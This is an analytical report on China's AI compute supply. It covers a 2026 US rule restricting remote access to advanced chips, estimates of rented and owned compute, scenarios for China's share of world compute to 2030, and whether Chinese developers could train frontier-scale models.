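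Chinese companies could have rented all 9 million H100e only if almost every other cloud customer in the world had rented nothing. They would also have struggled to pay for them. Datasection's contract for its first 5,000 B200s was worth $406 million. If it runs for three to five years, the price is about $7,000 to $12,000 a year for each H100e. At that price, 9 million would cost $64 billion to $107 billion a year. Tencent's capital spending in 2025 was about 79 billion yuan, or $12 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*.

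King thinks the true figure is probably close to 670,000, if the press reports are accurate. That would still add over 60% to the 1.1 million H100e that China had bought legally or made by the end of 2025. But journalists have surely missed some contracts. Aqib Zakaria's ChinaTalk estimate of about 1 million for the same period includes an allowance for unreported clusters, which probably explains most of the difference.

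The Institute for Progress gives only percentages, so the table applies them to the baseline for China's owned stock. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports the institute's forecast that rented chips will supply about a third of China's compute by the end of 2027.

| Estimate | Date | Rented H100e |
|---|---|---|
| King, lower bound | May 2026 | 670,000 |
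| ChinaTalk, first model | End of 2025 | 1.0 million (0.6–1.8 million) |
| Institute for Progress, 24% of the total | End of 2026 | 0.9 million |
| ChinaTalk, second model | November 2026 | 1.2 million |
| Institute for Progress, a third of the total | End of 2027 | 2.0 million |

Applying one analyst's percentages to another's estimate of the stock can give wrong numbers. If 1.2 million rented H100e is a fifth of the total in ChinaTalk's second model, Chinese companies must own about 4.8 million, two thirds more than the baseline of 2.9 million for the end of 2026. ChinaTalk presumably assumes more smuggling or more domestic production. The Institute for Progress may also have used a different estimate of the owned stock, in which case the 0.9 and 2.0 million in the table are wrong even if its percentages are right.

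### What the November rule requires

Before the rule, BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The new section 744.24 of the export regulations instead bases its controls on who uses the chips. Its limit of 12 million TPP applies to companies from Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). It also covers foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries.

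The limit, about 760 H100s, is equivalent to 334 B200s or 223 B300s. ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster would be more than 100 times larger. Splitting a cluster between sites doesn't avoid the limit if the sites work as a single pool. Chinese companies could still rent smaller amounts from unconnected data centres, but they would need more than 1,300 such centres to replace 1 million H100e. The rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

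The rule requires the supplier to obtain records of a large data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls each customer. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before shipping. Press reports have described a stricter duty, under which large data centres must certify that they don't serve Chinese customers.

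A second requirement applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips there regardless of who will use them, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. According to Holland & Knight, the United Arab Emirates has a similar requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies. The exemption for American companies does not extend to section 744.24, so Oracle can import chips into Malaysia without the country licence but needs permission to rent more than the threshold to ByteDance.

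Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect on 19 November could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days. Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define "significant" or say which prohibition these licences would lift. The rule also treats a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a new transfer, so an operator may need permission even for chips it installed years ago.

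According to BIS, some older contracts may already have broken the rules. BIS now claims that a 2023 control always required a licence when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute. Tencent's exclusive use of the Osaka site seems to meet that condition, but Datasection has said that the Commerce Department and Nvidia approved its use of the chips. BIS advises companies that violated the 2023 control to report themselves.

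The rule has two notable gaps. It does not cover chips in data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this. Chinese companies can also use any number of chips abroad for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, provided the supplier reports the arrangement. ByteDance could in principle move some of that work overseas and free chips at home for training.

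### Who loses the chips, and who gets them

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). At the roughly $52,000 that Datasection agreed to pay for each B300, that much revenue would buy 1.9 to 2.7 million H100e of compute. The forecast suggests that Chinese companies were about to rent far more than they do now. The conversion is crude, since Nvidia's next generation should provide more compute per dollar and some of the lost sales might have served customers outside China.

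Nvidia replied that it would lose no revenue overall because other buyers were waiting. UDN's *算力有買家、AI 支出未見頂 輝達財務長談資金與供電兩道關卡* reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said on 1 December that some large cloud companies had planned to offer capacity to Chinese customers, but most had told Nvidia they could reassign it. After taking the rule into account, Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth for the next fiscal year from 70% to 75%.

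Jefferies could be right about Chinese demand even if Nvidia is right about its own revenue. Chips already in use could also be rented to other customers. Datasection said before the rule that if US policy changed, it could cancel its contracts and easily find new customers, with perhaps a week's interruption. The rule would therefore take compute away from Chinese users without necessarily reducing the world's supply.

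Tencent expects the rule to hurt mainly training. Its president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably slow the company's next model. But its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, saw no substantial effect on cloud revenue, because the cloud business mostly runs finished models, which it can do with a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips. Tencent has an interest in reassuring investors, but its view that training would suffer most fits ChinaTalk's finding that rented chips matter more for training than you would expect from their share of the total. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad, and said it was still assessing the consequences.

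China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the new restrictions departed from the consensus between the two countries' leaders and disrupted the global chip supply chain, according to Global Times' *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*.

### Full and partial compliance in 2027

Both cases start from about 1 million rented H100e at the end of 2026, which is between the Institute for Progress's figure and ChinaTalk's. We assume the total would double to 2 million by the end of 2027 without the rule.

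Under full compliance, BIS grants no licences, providers cut off Chinese customers by 17 February, and the amount that remains legal is negligible. Under partial compliance, new chips stop arriving but existing contracts continue, with or without a licence.

The partial case is plausible because the rule gives different companies different incentives. A supplier that ships chips in violation of the rule is directly liable. Data centres that keep serving Chinese customers without a licence face the threat of future export restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That threat is serious for a cloud company planning to expand, but less so for one that has all the chips it needs and a customer committed for five years.

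| H100e at the end of 2027 | Owned | Rented | Total | Lost to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4.0 million | 2.0 million | 6.0 million | |
| Partial compliance | 4.0 million | 1.0 million | 5.0 million | 1.0 million |
| Full compliance | 4.0 million | 0 | 4.0 million | 2.0 million |

Full compliance would take away a third of Chinese users' total compute at the end of 2027, and partial compliance a sixth. The average loss over the year would be smaller. If rentals would otherwise have grown steadily, it would be about 1.4 million H100e under full compliance and about 500,000 under partial compliance.

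The owned stock is the same in every row because the table doesn't account for how China would respond. Companies might smuggle more chips, or Beijing might let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. If all 600,000 reached Chinese data centres, they would make up for nearly a third of the loss under full compliance.

The size of the loss is largely guesswork. If Chinese companies rented only 670,000 H100e, King's figure, and never planned to rent more, full compliance would remove all of it and partial compliance would remove none. If they had been about to add the 1.9 to 2.7 million implied by Jefferies' forecast, full compliance would remove 2.9 to 3.7 million, which could be nearly as much as they own.

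Enforcement is just as uncertain. BIS will review licence applications case by case and has not said how it will decide them. ChinaTalk reports that the agency expects about a hundred more applications a year. It also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed it to issue. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule, because the agency earlier supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which Congress has not passed. If BIS licensed most existing providers and their expansion plans, Chinese companies might lose very little.

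## How far does each scenario move China's share of world compute by 2030?

China owned about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Under present controls its stock would more than triple by the end of 2028, but its share would fall to about 2% because the rest of the world is buying chips much faster. By the end of 2030 the share could be from 1.7% to 3.3%. Large H200 sales or more smuggling would raise it for a year or two. A breakthrough in Chinese memory production would raise it more, but only to 4 or 5% in 2030.

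### How much compute will the world have?

The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during that year, so buyers added about 13 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts sales growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year. If that rate continues, buyers will add about 33 million in 2026.

We can also estimate world output from Nvidia's production. Epoch AI expects the company to produce 23 million H100e in 2026 and nearly 100 million in 2028, and a constant growth rate would give about 48 million in 2027. There don't seem to be comparable forecasts for Google, Amazon or AMD, so we have to infer other companies' output from Nvidia's share of the total. Mreža's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, a Croatian article on Epoch AI's data, puts that share at more than 60%. At 65%, the world would add 35 million H100e in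 2026, close to the 33 million from the sales trend.

The remaining 12 million is plausible. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second.

| | World additions (H100e) | World stock at year's end (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | 35 million | 55 million |
| 2027 | 75 million | 130 million |
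| 2028 | 150 million | 280 million |
| 2029 and 2030 together | 420 million | 700 million |

The totals for 2027 and 2028 could easily be too low. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's share of the world's HBM will fall from 52% in 2026 to 44% in the next two years. If Nvidia's competitors got as much compute from each gigabyte of HBM as Nvidia does, the world would have about 400 million H100e at the end of 2028.

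The most useful forecast for 2030 is Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future in AI and measures compute in gigawatts. It projects that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 by 2031. Annual growth would slow from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold, mainly because of a shortage of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

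Converting gigawatts into chips requires a further assumption about power use. At the end of 2025, 20 million H100e needed 30 gigawatts, or about 1.5 kilowatts each. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, expects the power needed per H100e to fall by about a fifth each year. After five years it would be about half a kilowatt, and 370 gigawatts would run roughly 720 million H100e. If the Europe 2031 figure is for the end of 2031 rather than the beginning, the estimate for the end of 2030 drops to about 580 million. The 700 million in the table is therefore much less certain than the earlier totals.

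### One shipment, followed to 2030

Suppose Washington, Beijing and Nvidia all allow 0.9 million H200s into China in 2027, which is roughly the cap in the January rule. China would own 2.9 million H100e at the start of the year, and its own factories would add 1.1 million. Its share at the end of 2027 would be

(2.9 + 1.1 + 0.9) / 130 = 3.8%

Without the H200s, China would own 4.0 million of the world's 130 million H100e, or 3.1%, so the shipment raises its share by 0.7 percentage points. Chinese factories then add 1.8 million H100e in 2028. With the H200s, China would own 6.7 million out of 280 million, or 2.4%, compared with 2.1% without them. By the end of 2030, the gain shrinks to about 0.1 points even if all the H200s are still running, because the world's stock would be more than five times as large as when they arrived.

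China's share of additions changes more abruptly. With the sale, it would be 2.7% in 2027 instead of 1.5%. In 2028, it would be 1.2% with or without the sale.

### The scenarios on one scale

The next table applies the same calculation to each scenario. The results are our own arithmetic, based on inputs from Epoch AI, the Institute for Progress and others, and none is a published forecast.

For 2027 and 2028, the low end of each range assumes that Huawei stops making chips with slower memory after 2026, and the high end assumes that it makes twice as many. For 2030, the row for present controls assumes that CXMT triples its capacity and Huawei makes 3–9 million H100e that year. At the low end, Huawei's Ascend 980 is no faster than its predecessor. Tighter tool controls would cut Huawei's 2030 output to 1–4 million, and an HBM breakthrough would raise it to 12–18 million. Other Chinese designers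 add a third to each of these numbers. Output in 2029 falls between the figures for 2028 and 2030.

Both H200 rows assume that all the chips arrive in 2027 and none arrive later. The smuggling row covers two to five times the 2025 flow. The other rows include no finished chips smuggled after 2025.

| China's owned stock in millions of H100e (share of world stock) | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
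|---|---|---|---|
| Present controls | 3.6–4.4 (2.8–3.4%) | 5.0–6.5 (1.8–2.3%) | 12–23 (1.7–3.3%) |
| Tighter tool controls | 3.6–4.4 (2.8–3.4%) | 4.4–6.5 (1.6–2.3%) | 7–15 (1.0–2.1%) |
| H200 sales at the cap | 4.4–5.4 (3.4–4.2%) | 5.8–7.5 (2.1–2.7%) | 13–24 (1.9–3.4%) |
| H200 sales of 2 to 5.5 million | 5.6–9.9 (4.3–7.6%) | 7.0–12.0 (2.5–4.3%) | 14–29 (2.0–4.1%) |
| HBM breakthrough | | | 26–37 (3.7–5.3%) |
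| Expanded smuggling | 5.6–8.3 (4.3–6.4%) | 8.3–13.6 (3.0–4.9%) | |

The shares are based on the central world totals. If the world had 400 million H100e at the end of 2028, every share in the 2028 column would be 30% lower.

The HBM breakthrough scenario has no entries for 2027 and 2028 because the optimistic estimates of Chinese memory output are for 2030. Nobody has projected smuggling as far as 2030, and its effect would depend on which chips smugglers brought in. If they brought in 560,000 Blackwells a year until 2030, they would add about 6 million H100e to the stock under present controls. If they switched to the same number of Nvidia's Rubin chips for the last two years, those two years alone would add about 10 million H100e, because each Rubin equals nearly 9 H100e.

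The first row is probably too low, since smuggling is unlikely to stop. Even at its 2025 rate, it would add 1.3 million H100e by the end of 2027, more than Nvidia could sell under the January cap.

Chinese companies have also tried to buy H200s outside the rule for exports to China. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without action. Those chips would have counted as Chinese-owned and raised China's share of world compute at the end of 2027 by almost a percentage point.

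### Why a sale fades and a factory doesn't

If the world's stock grows by a factor g in a year, then

new share = (old share + (g − 1) × share of additions) / g

The world's stock of AI compute grows about 2.2-fold in 2028, so each percentage point of world share that China gained in 2027 shrinks to a little under half a point a year later. The stock grows another 2.5-fold between 2028 and 2030, which reduces the gain to less than a fifth of a point.

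A change in yearly production capacity affects China's compute stock every year. The HBM breakthrough would give China about 12 million more H100e in 2030 than it would have under present controls, over twice as many as the largest H200 sale in the table would add, and the factories could keep adding more in 2031. Tighter tool controls would reduce yearly capacity, so their effect would also build over time. They barely change the stock by 2028 but could cut it by more than a third by 2030.

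A steady flow of smuggled chips equivalent to 1.3 million H100e a year would be 1.7% of world additions in 2027 but only 0.9% in 2028, so smuggling capacity has to keep growing for smuggled chips to keep their share.

Under present controls, China's share of additions falls from about 3% in 2026 to 1.2% in 2028. It could then recover to 2–6% in 2030, because Chinese memory production would expand rapidly as growth elsewhere slowed. China's share of the stock would stop falling soon after 2028, and at the high end it would rise. This turning point depends on uncertain forecasts of CXMT's expansion and the global slowdown. If world additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year, China's share would continue to shrink even with a breakthrough.

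Recent data show the same divergence. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch AI's customs-based estimates, says the United States received 60 to 63% of new AI compute each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025, and 78% in the first half of 2026. China got 18% of the chips sold since 2022 but less than 10% of the computing power.

### Rented compute

Rented chips, which count towards their foreign owners' share, matter more in 2027 than most of the sales scenarios. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that, before the November rule, the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies' rented compute to grow from 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That is well above the 2 million you get by applying the institute's percentages to the smaller baseline for China's owned stock.

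| Rented by Chinese companies at the end of 2027 | H100e | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, Institute for Progress | 2.8 million | 2.2% |
| No rule, doubling from 1 million | 2.0 million | 1.5% |
| Partial compliance with the rule | 1.0 million | 0.8% |
| Full compliance | 0 | 0% |

If the Institute for Progress is right, full compliance would take away about three times as much compute as H200 sales at the cap would add.

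The institute forecasts that the compute Chinese companies can use, owned and rented, will rise from 4.6 million H100e in 2026 to 8.8 million at the end of 2027. Without the rented part, the figures are 3.6 million and 6.0 million, compared with 2.9 million and 4.0 million in this report's projections under present controls. Smuggling probably explains much of the difference. *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the institute attributes a fifth of China's supply to smuggled chips. China would own about 4.6% of the world's compute at the end of 2027 on the institute's figures.

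Few estimates extend beyond 2027. ChinaTalk reports that SemiAnalysis had expected Chinese cloud giants to lease nearly 4 gigawatts abroad by 2029, twice what they lease now. At the efficiency assumed for 2029, that would be about 6 million H100e, or a little over 1% of the world total. So even without the rule, leasing abroad would probably not have kept up with the growth of world compute.

### Does the order survive a different measure?

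H100e is based on arithmetic speed, but Chinese chips compare better with the H100 on memory bandwidth. An H200 has 1.4 times the bandwidth of an H100, while a smuggled Blackwell is worth about the same number of H100s on either measure.

| Change in China's stock by the end of 2028, compared with present controls | Millions of H100s by speed | Millions of H100s by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter tool controls | −0.7 to 0 | −1.9 to 0 |
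| H200 sales at the cap | +0.8 to 1.0 | +1.1 to 1.4 |
| H200 sales of 2 to 5.5 million | +2.0 to 5.5 | +2.9 to 7.9 |
| Expanded smuggling | +3.2 to 7.1 | +3.3 to 7.4 |

Tighter tool controls remove less compute by 2028 than the capped H200 sales add when compute is measured by chip speed, but they could remove more when it is measured by memory bandwidth. Measuring by bandwidth also puts the largest H200 sale slightly ahead of the largest smuggling case. The HBM breakthrough still ranks first in 2030, and by a wider margin, because a chip like the planned Ascend 970 would have twice the speed of an H100 but more than four times its bandwidth.

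The starting stock changes even more with the choice of measure. China's 1.5 million H20s equal about 225,000 H100s by speed but 1.8 million by bandwidth, enough alone to double the 1.8 million H100e that China owned at the end of 2025.

Bandwidth alone is not enough to judge how well a chip runs AI models. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index uses arithmetic, memory and the links between chips to estimate how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent with a long history in memory. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that the world's capacity on this index grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided 73% of the capacity on the index, but only half of the arithmetic.

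On this index, a GB300 counts as eight H200s. The whole January cap would then equal little more than 110,000 GB300s, and smuggling would easily add more compute than any H200 sale in the table. This probably overstates smuggling's advantage, since smugglers prefer Blackwell servers simpler than the GB300's rack-scale systems. The index also doesn't account for software quality, and when Epoch AI tested it on the Chinese model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput.

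The size of the starting stock matters much less. China's owned stock at the end of 2025 would be 1.1 million H100e without smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk's count of 2.8 million, which includes rentals, is a generous upper limit. Between these two starting points, China's share under present controls ranges from 2.5% to 3.9% at the end of 2027 and from 1.8% to 2.4% a year later. The order of the scenarios stays the same because a different starting point shifts every row by the same amount.

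### How earlier forecasts have fared

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, estimated that China had about 15% of the world's advanced AI chips, the United States 75% and everyone else 10%. It expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027, as smuggling continued at its existing rate and Chinese production grew.

The 15% figure was too high for the compute that Chinese companies own, but reasonable for the compute they use. At the end of 2025 they owned or rented about 2.8 million H100e, or 14% of the world total. The prediction that China's share would hold steady looks wrong whether it refers to compute owned or compute used. Even the Institute for Progress's forecast of 8.8 million H100e, which assumed no crackdown on renting, would be only about 7% of the world's compute at the end of 2027.

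In April 2025, Dean forecast that China's share of world compute would stay roughly constant at 12%. He expected the world to have 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, not far below the actual 20 million. That implied about 2.2 million for China, which was close but a little high. For the end of 2027 he expected 100 million worldwide, which implies 12 million for China. The world will probably have more than 100 million, and China will probably have far fewer than 12 million unless Nvidia sells it several million chips and smuggling also grows.

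McGuire's forecast for the Council on Foreign Relations, which compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's, looks more accurate so far because Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026 is close to his high case.

Europe 2031 is the main outlier because it projects that China's share will rise to around 15% by 2031. However, it measures share by power, and Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. China already has 11% by power, against 5% in H100e. If that ratio holds, 15% of the power would mean 6 or 7% of the compute, which is still more than the HBM breakthrough would give China in 2030.

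Forecasts from inside China for 2030 are much lower. According to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, the research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur expect the country's AI compute to reach 2,576 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) in 2026 and 10,524 in 2030. 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) reports that a Chinese government research centre similarly counted 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026 and expects nearly 10,000 by 2030.

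If these are 16-bit operations, as in earlier Chinese statistics, 2,592 exaflops equals about 2.6 million H100e, close to the 2.9 million expected at the end of 2026. The 2030 forecasts would then equal 10 to 11 million H100e, or about 1.5% of the world's compute, a little below the range for present controls. The gap could mean that the assumption about CXMT's expansion is too generous. But IDC's forecasts have been far too low before. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) cites its earlier forecast of 2,782 exaflops by 2028, which China had nearly reached two years early.

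Shipments in the first half of 2026 also roughly match the baseline. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, a Reuters report on IDC data, gives 572,000 chips from Huawei and 678,000 from Nvidia, out of 2 million. At the average performance Epoch AI expects for 2026, Huawei's chips equal about 340,000 H100e. The roughly 760,000 chips from other vendors, mostly weaker Chinese designs, might add 110,000 to 190,000 H100e. Excluding Nvidia's chips, the total is around half a million H100e in six months, compared with the 1.1 million the baseline assumes for the year.

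Nvidia's 678,000 chips are harder to convert to H100e because IDC didn't say which products they were or whether it had counted smuggled ones. They would add only 100,000 H100e if they were all as weak as the H20, but nearly 1.6 million if they were all B300s, which is more than China is likely to make in 2026. Customs data suggest that the baseline misses some chips. Epoch AI estimates that China has received about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, including the chips it makes itself. By mid-2026 that would be roughly 3 million H100e, about 700,000 more than the baseline implies.

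## Could China train frontier-scale models in each scenario?

A large Chinese company could probably repeat the largest known training run of 2025 in any of the scenarios. Matching the largest runs of 2027 or 2028 would be much harder. Under present controls, China could do it only if training runs grow slowly and one developer gets an unusually large share of the country's chips. China would not have enough compute in any scenario for several companies to train frontier models while also running experiments and serving users on an American scale, though it might have enough for two in the scenario with the largest H200 sales.

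### From chips to a training run

The computation in a training run is

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

where utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into training the model. Suppose a company runs 100,000 H200s in FP8 for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 35% utilisation. Each chip has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, so the total is

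100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 5.4 × 10²⁶

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than any other known training run. On the same assumptions, a run of that size would need 93,000 H100e. Training for 180 days would halve the number of chips needed, and training in 16 bits would roughly double it.

Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. No public estimates appear to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether that growth has continued. The table projects the compute of the largest training run forward from Grok 4. In the fast case, it keeps growing fivefold a year. In the slow case, it grows only as fast as the world's stock of AI compute.

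| Year | Operations, fast case | H100e for 90 days, fast case | H100e for 90 days, slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 93,000 | 93,000 |
| 2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 460,000 | 260,000 |
| 2027 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 2.3 million | 600,000 |
| 2028 | 6.3 × 10²⁸ | 12 million | 1.3 million |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 290 million | 3.2 million |

The fast case can't last until 2030, because a single training run would then occupy about 40% of the AI compute expected worldwide. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that growth will slow within a few years. OpenAI and Anthropic can now expand by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but eventually they can grow only as fast as chip production. The fast case is plausible for 2027, but 2030 will probably be much closer to the slow case.

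### What a leading developer needs

A developer needs far more compute than the final training run uses, because it first tests designs and data on smaller models and later refines the finished model. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, thinks the final run may be a fifth or less of the total. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reaches a similar conclusion for OpenAI and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If a 90-day run uses a fifth of a year's research compute, the developer needs about 1.2 times as many chips as the run uses, and needs them all year. Serving users takes additional chips.

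American developers have much larger fleets than this minimum. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e, Anthropic more than 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. OpenAI had nearly as much compute as all Chinese owners combined. A 90-day training run the size of Grok 4's would have occupied about 14% of xAI's chips and 5% of OpenAI's.

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. The company expects its data centres to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts and chips' energy efficiency keeps improving at about the recent rate, OpenAI would have 17 to 19 million H100e at the end of 2027, while China would own about 4 million under present controls.

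Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents data on five developers, all of them American. The reported Chinese clusters give some idea of what one company can do:

- ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s in Malaysia could perform about 4.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, nearly as many as Grok 4 took.
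- The 10,000 H200s that several Chinese internet companies each received in 2026 could perform about 5 × 10²⁵, a tenth of Grok 4.
- DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July 2026 that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. They would be worth only 8,000 H100e if they were Ascend 950s. The figure comes from a leaked transcript, which Cunningham examines.

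### Can China make up for a small share by concentrating it?

The AI Futures Project argued in 2025 that a country's total compute matters less than how much it puts into a single project. In its scenario, American compute stays divided among many companies, while China has 15% of world compute and puts two thirds of it into one national project. The leading American project has 15 to 20% of world compute, at most twice as much as the Chinese one.

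The argument is much weaker if China has a smaller share. Under present controls, China would own about 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2027. A national project with two thirds of that compute would have 2.7 million H100e, about a seventh of what OpenAI might have.

Concentrating compute could still help with a single run. If it could all be used together, 2.7 million H100e would be enough even for the fast case in 2027. But Cunningham points out that a developer can't simply combine chips from different Chinese designers into one training cluster, because they use different software, networks and number formats. Smuggled chips are also scattered among many buyers.

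A project that used only Ascend 950DTs would avoid the problem of mixing chips. Huawei could make about 1.3 million of them by the end of 2027 if it used all its Chinese HBM for this model. Together they would be equivalent to 660,000 H100s. At 35% utilisation, they could perform 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, which is slightly more than the slow case requires but only just over a quarter of what the fast case requires. Under Cunningham's assumptions about Ascend chips, the total would be only 1.2 × 10²⁷.

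Huawei is already building clusters for training at roughly this scale. In September 2026 it said it was deploying and testing one with 256,000 Ascend 950s, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Huawei designs computing system linking one million artificial intelligence processors* (2026). Huawei's chief chip scientist, Liao Heng, expects six or seven Chinese labs to train models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns) over the next two years.

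The cluster would need 75 days for a training run as large as Grok 4's if it reached 30% of its FP8 speed without interruptions, or about six and a half months under Cunningham's assumptions. If the cluster uses 950DTs, it would take 80% of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Giving seven labs a cluster each would take 1.8 million chips, more 950DTs than Huawei is likely to have made by the end of 2027.

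### How large are Chinese training runs now?

The latest Chinese models for which estimates are possible took far less computation than Grok 4. They use a design called mixture of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only a small part of the model. A common approximation for the training compute is

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are those the model uses for each token, a word or piece of a word.

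| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | 48 billion | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |

Cunningham makes the same assumption about Kimi K3's training data but gives a slightly higher total, 2.4 × 10²⁵. The number of active parameters in DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from 4o4-ai, a site that reposts an AI newsletter, so that row is especially uncertain. No estimate appears to exist for Alibaba's latest Qwen models.

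Even Kimi K3 took only about a twentieth as many operations to train as Grok 4. The true gap may be smaller, because the formula counts only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It omits post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, where the model improves by trial and error.

The largest training run is also a poor guide to how much compute a good model needs. Epoch AI suspects that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, and some Western commentators consider Kimi K3 a frontier-class model. A Chinese company can therefore come close to frontier quality with less compute than the largest run used.

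### Can developers train on Chinese chips?

Chinese chips have had a mixed record in training. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In early June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chips as successful at running models but struggling to train them.

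Later that month, the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, the largest model yet trained entirely on Chinese chips, according to Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026). Meituan used more than 50,000 chips. Its *LongCat-2.0* reports that the company never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model, though outsiders can't verify this.

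Cunningham estimates that the LongCat-2.0 training run would have taken about 33 days at 30% utilisation, after allowing for lost time. Meituan hasn't named the chip but said it has less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. That rules out the Ascend 910C and 950 and suggests the older 910B or something similar. If it was the 910B, many of the chips probably contained Taiwanese logic dies and Korean memory. LongCat-2.0 is therefore better evidence of Chinese engineers' skill in running large clusters than of what Chinese factories can supply.

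The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* notes that the model beat GPT-5.5 on two programming benchmarks, but Cunningham cites independent tests that place it closer to Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

China Telecom has since pre-trained a smaller model, Xing4.1-Preview, on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. It has 17 billion active parameters, so training it on as much data as LongCat-2.0 would have taken about a third as many operations. To work around the chip's weaknesses, the company used 45 wider layers instead of 60, which sped up training by about 10%, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc huấn luyện mô hình AI 285 tỷ tham số*. VietTimes also reports that Alibaba is training its next models on its own chips and expects most later ones to rely entirely on domestic hardware.

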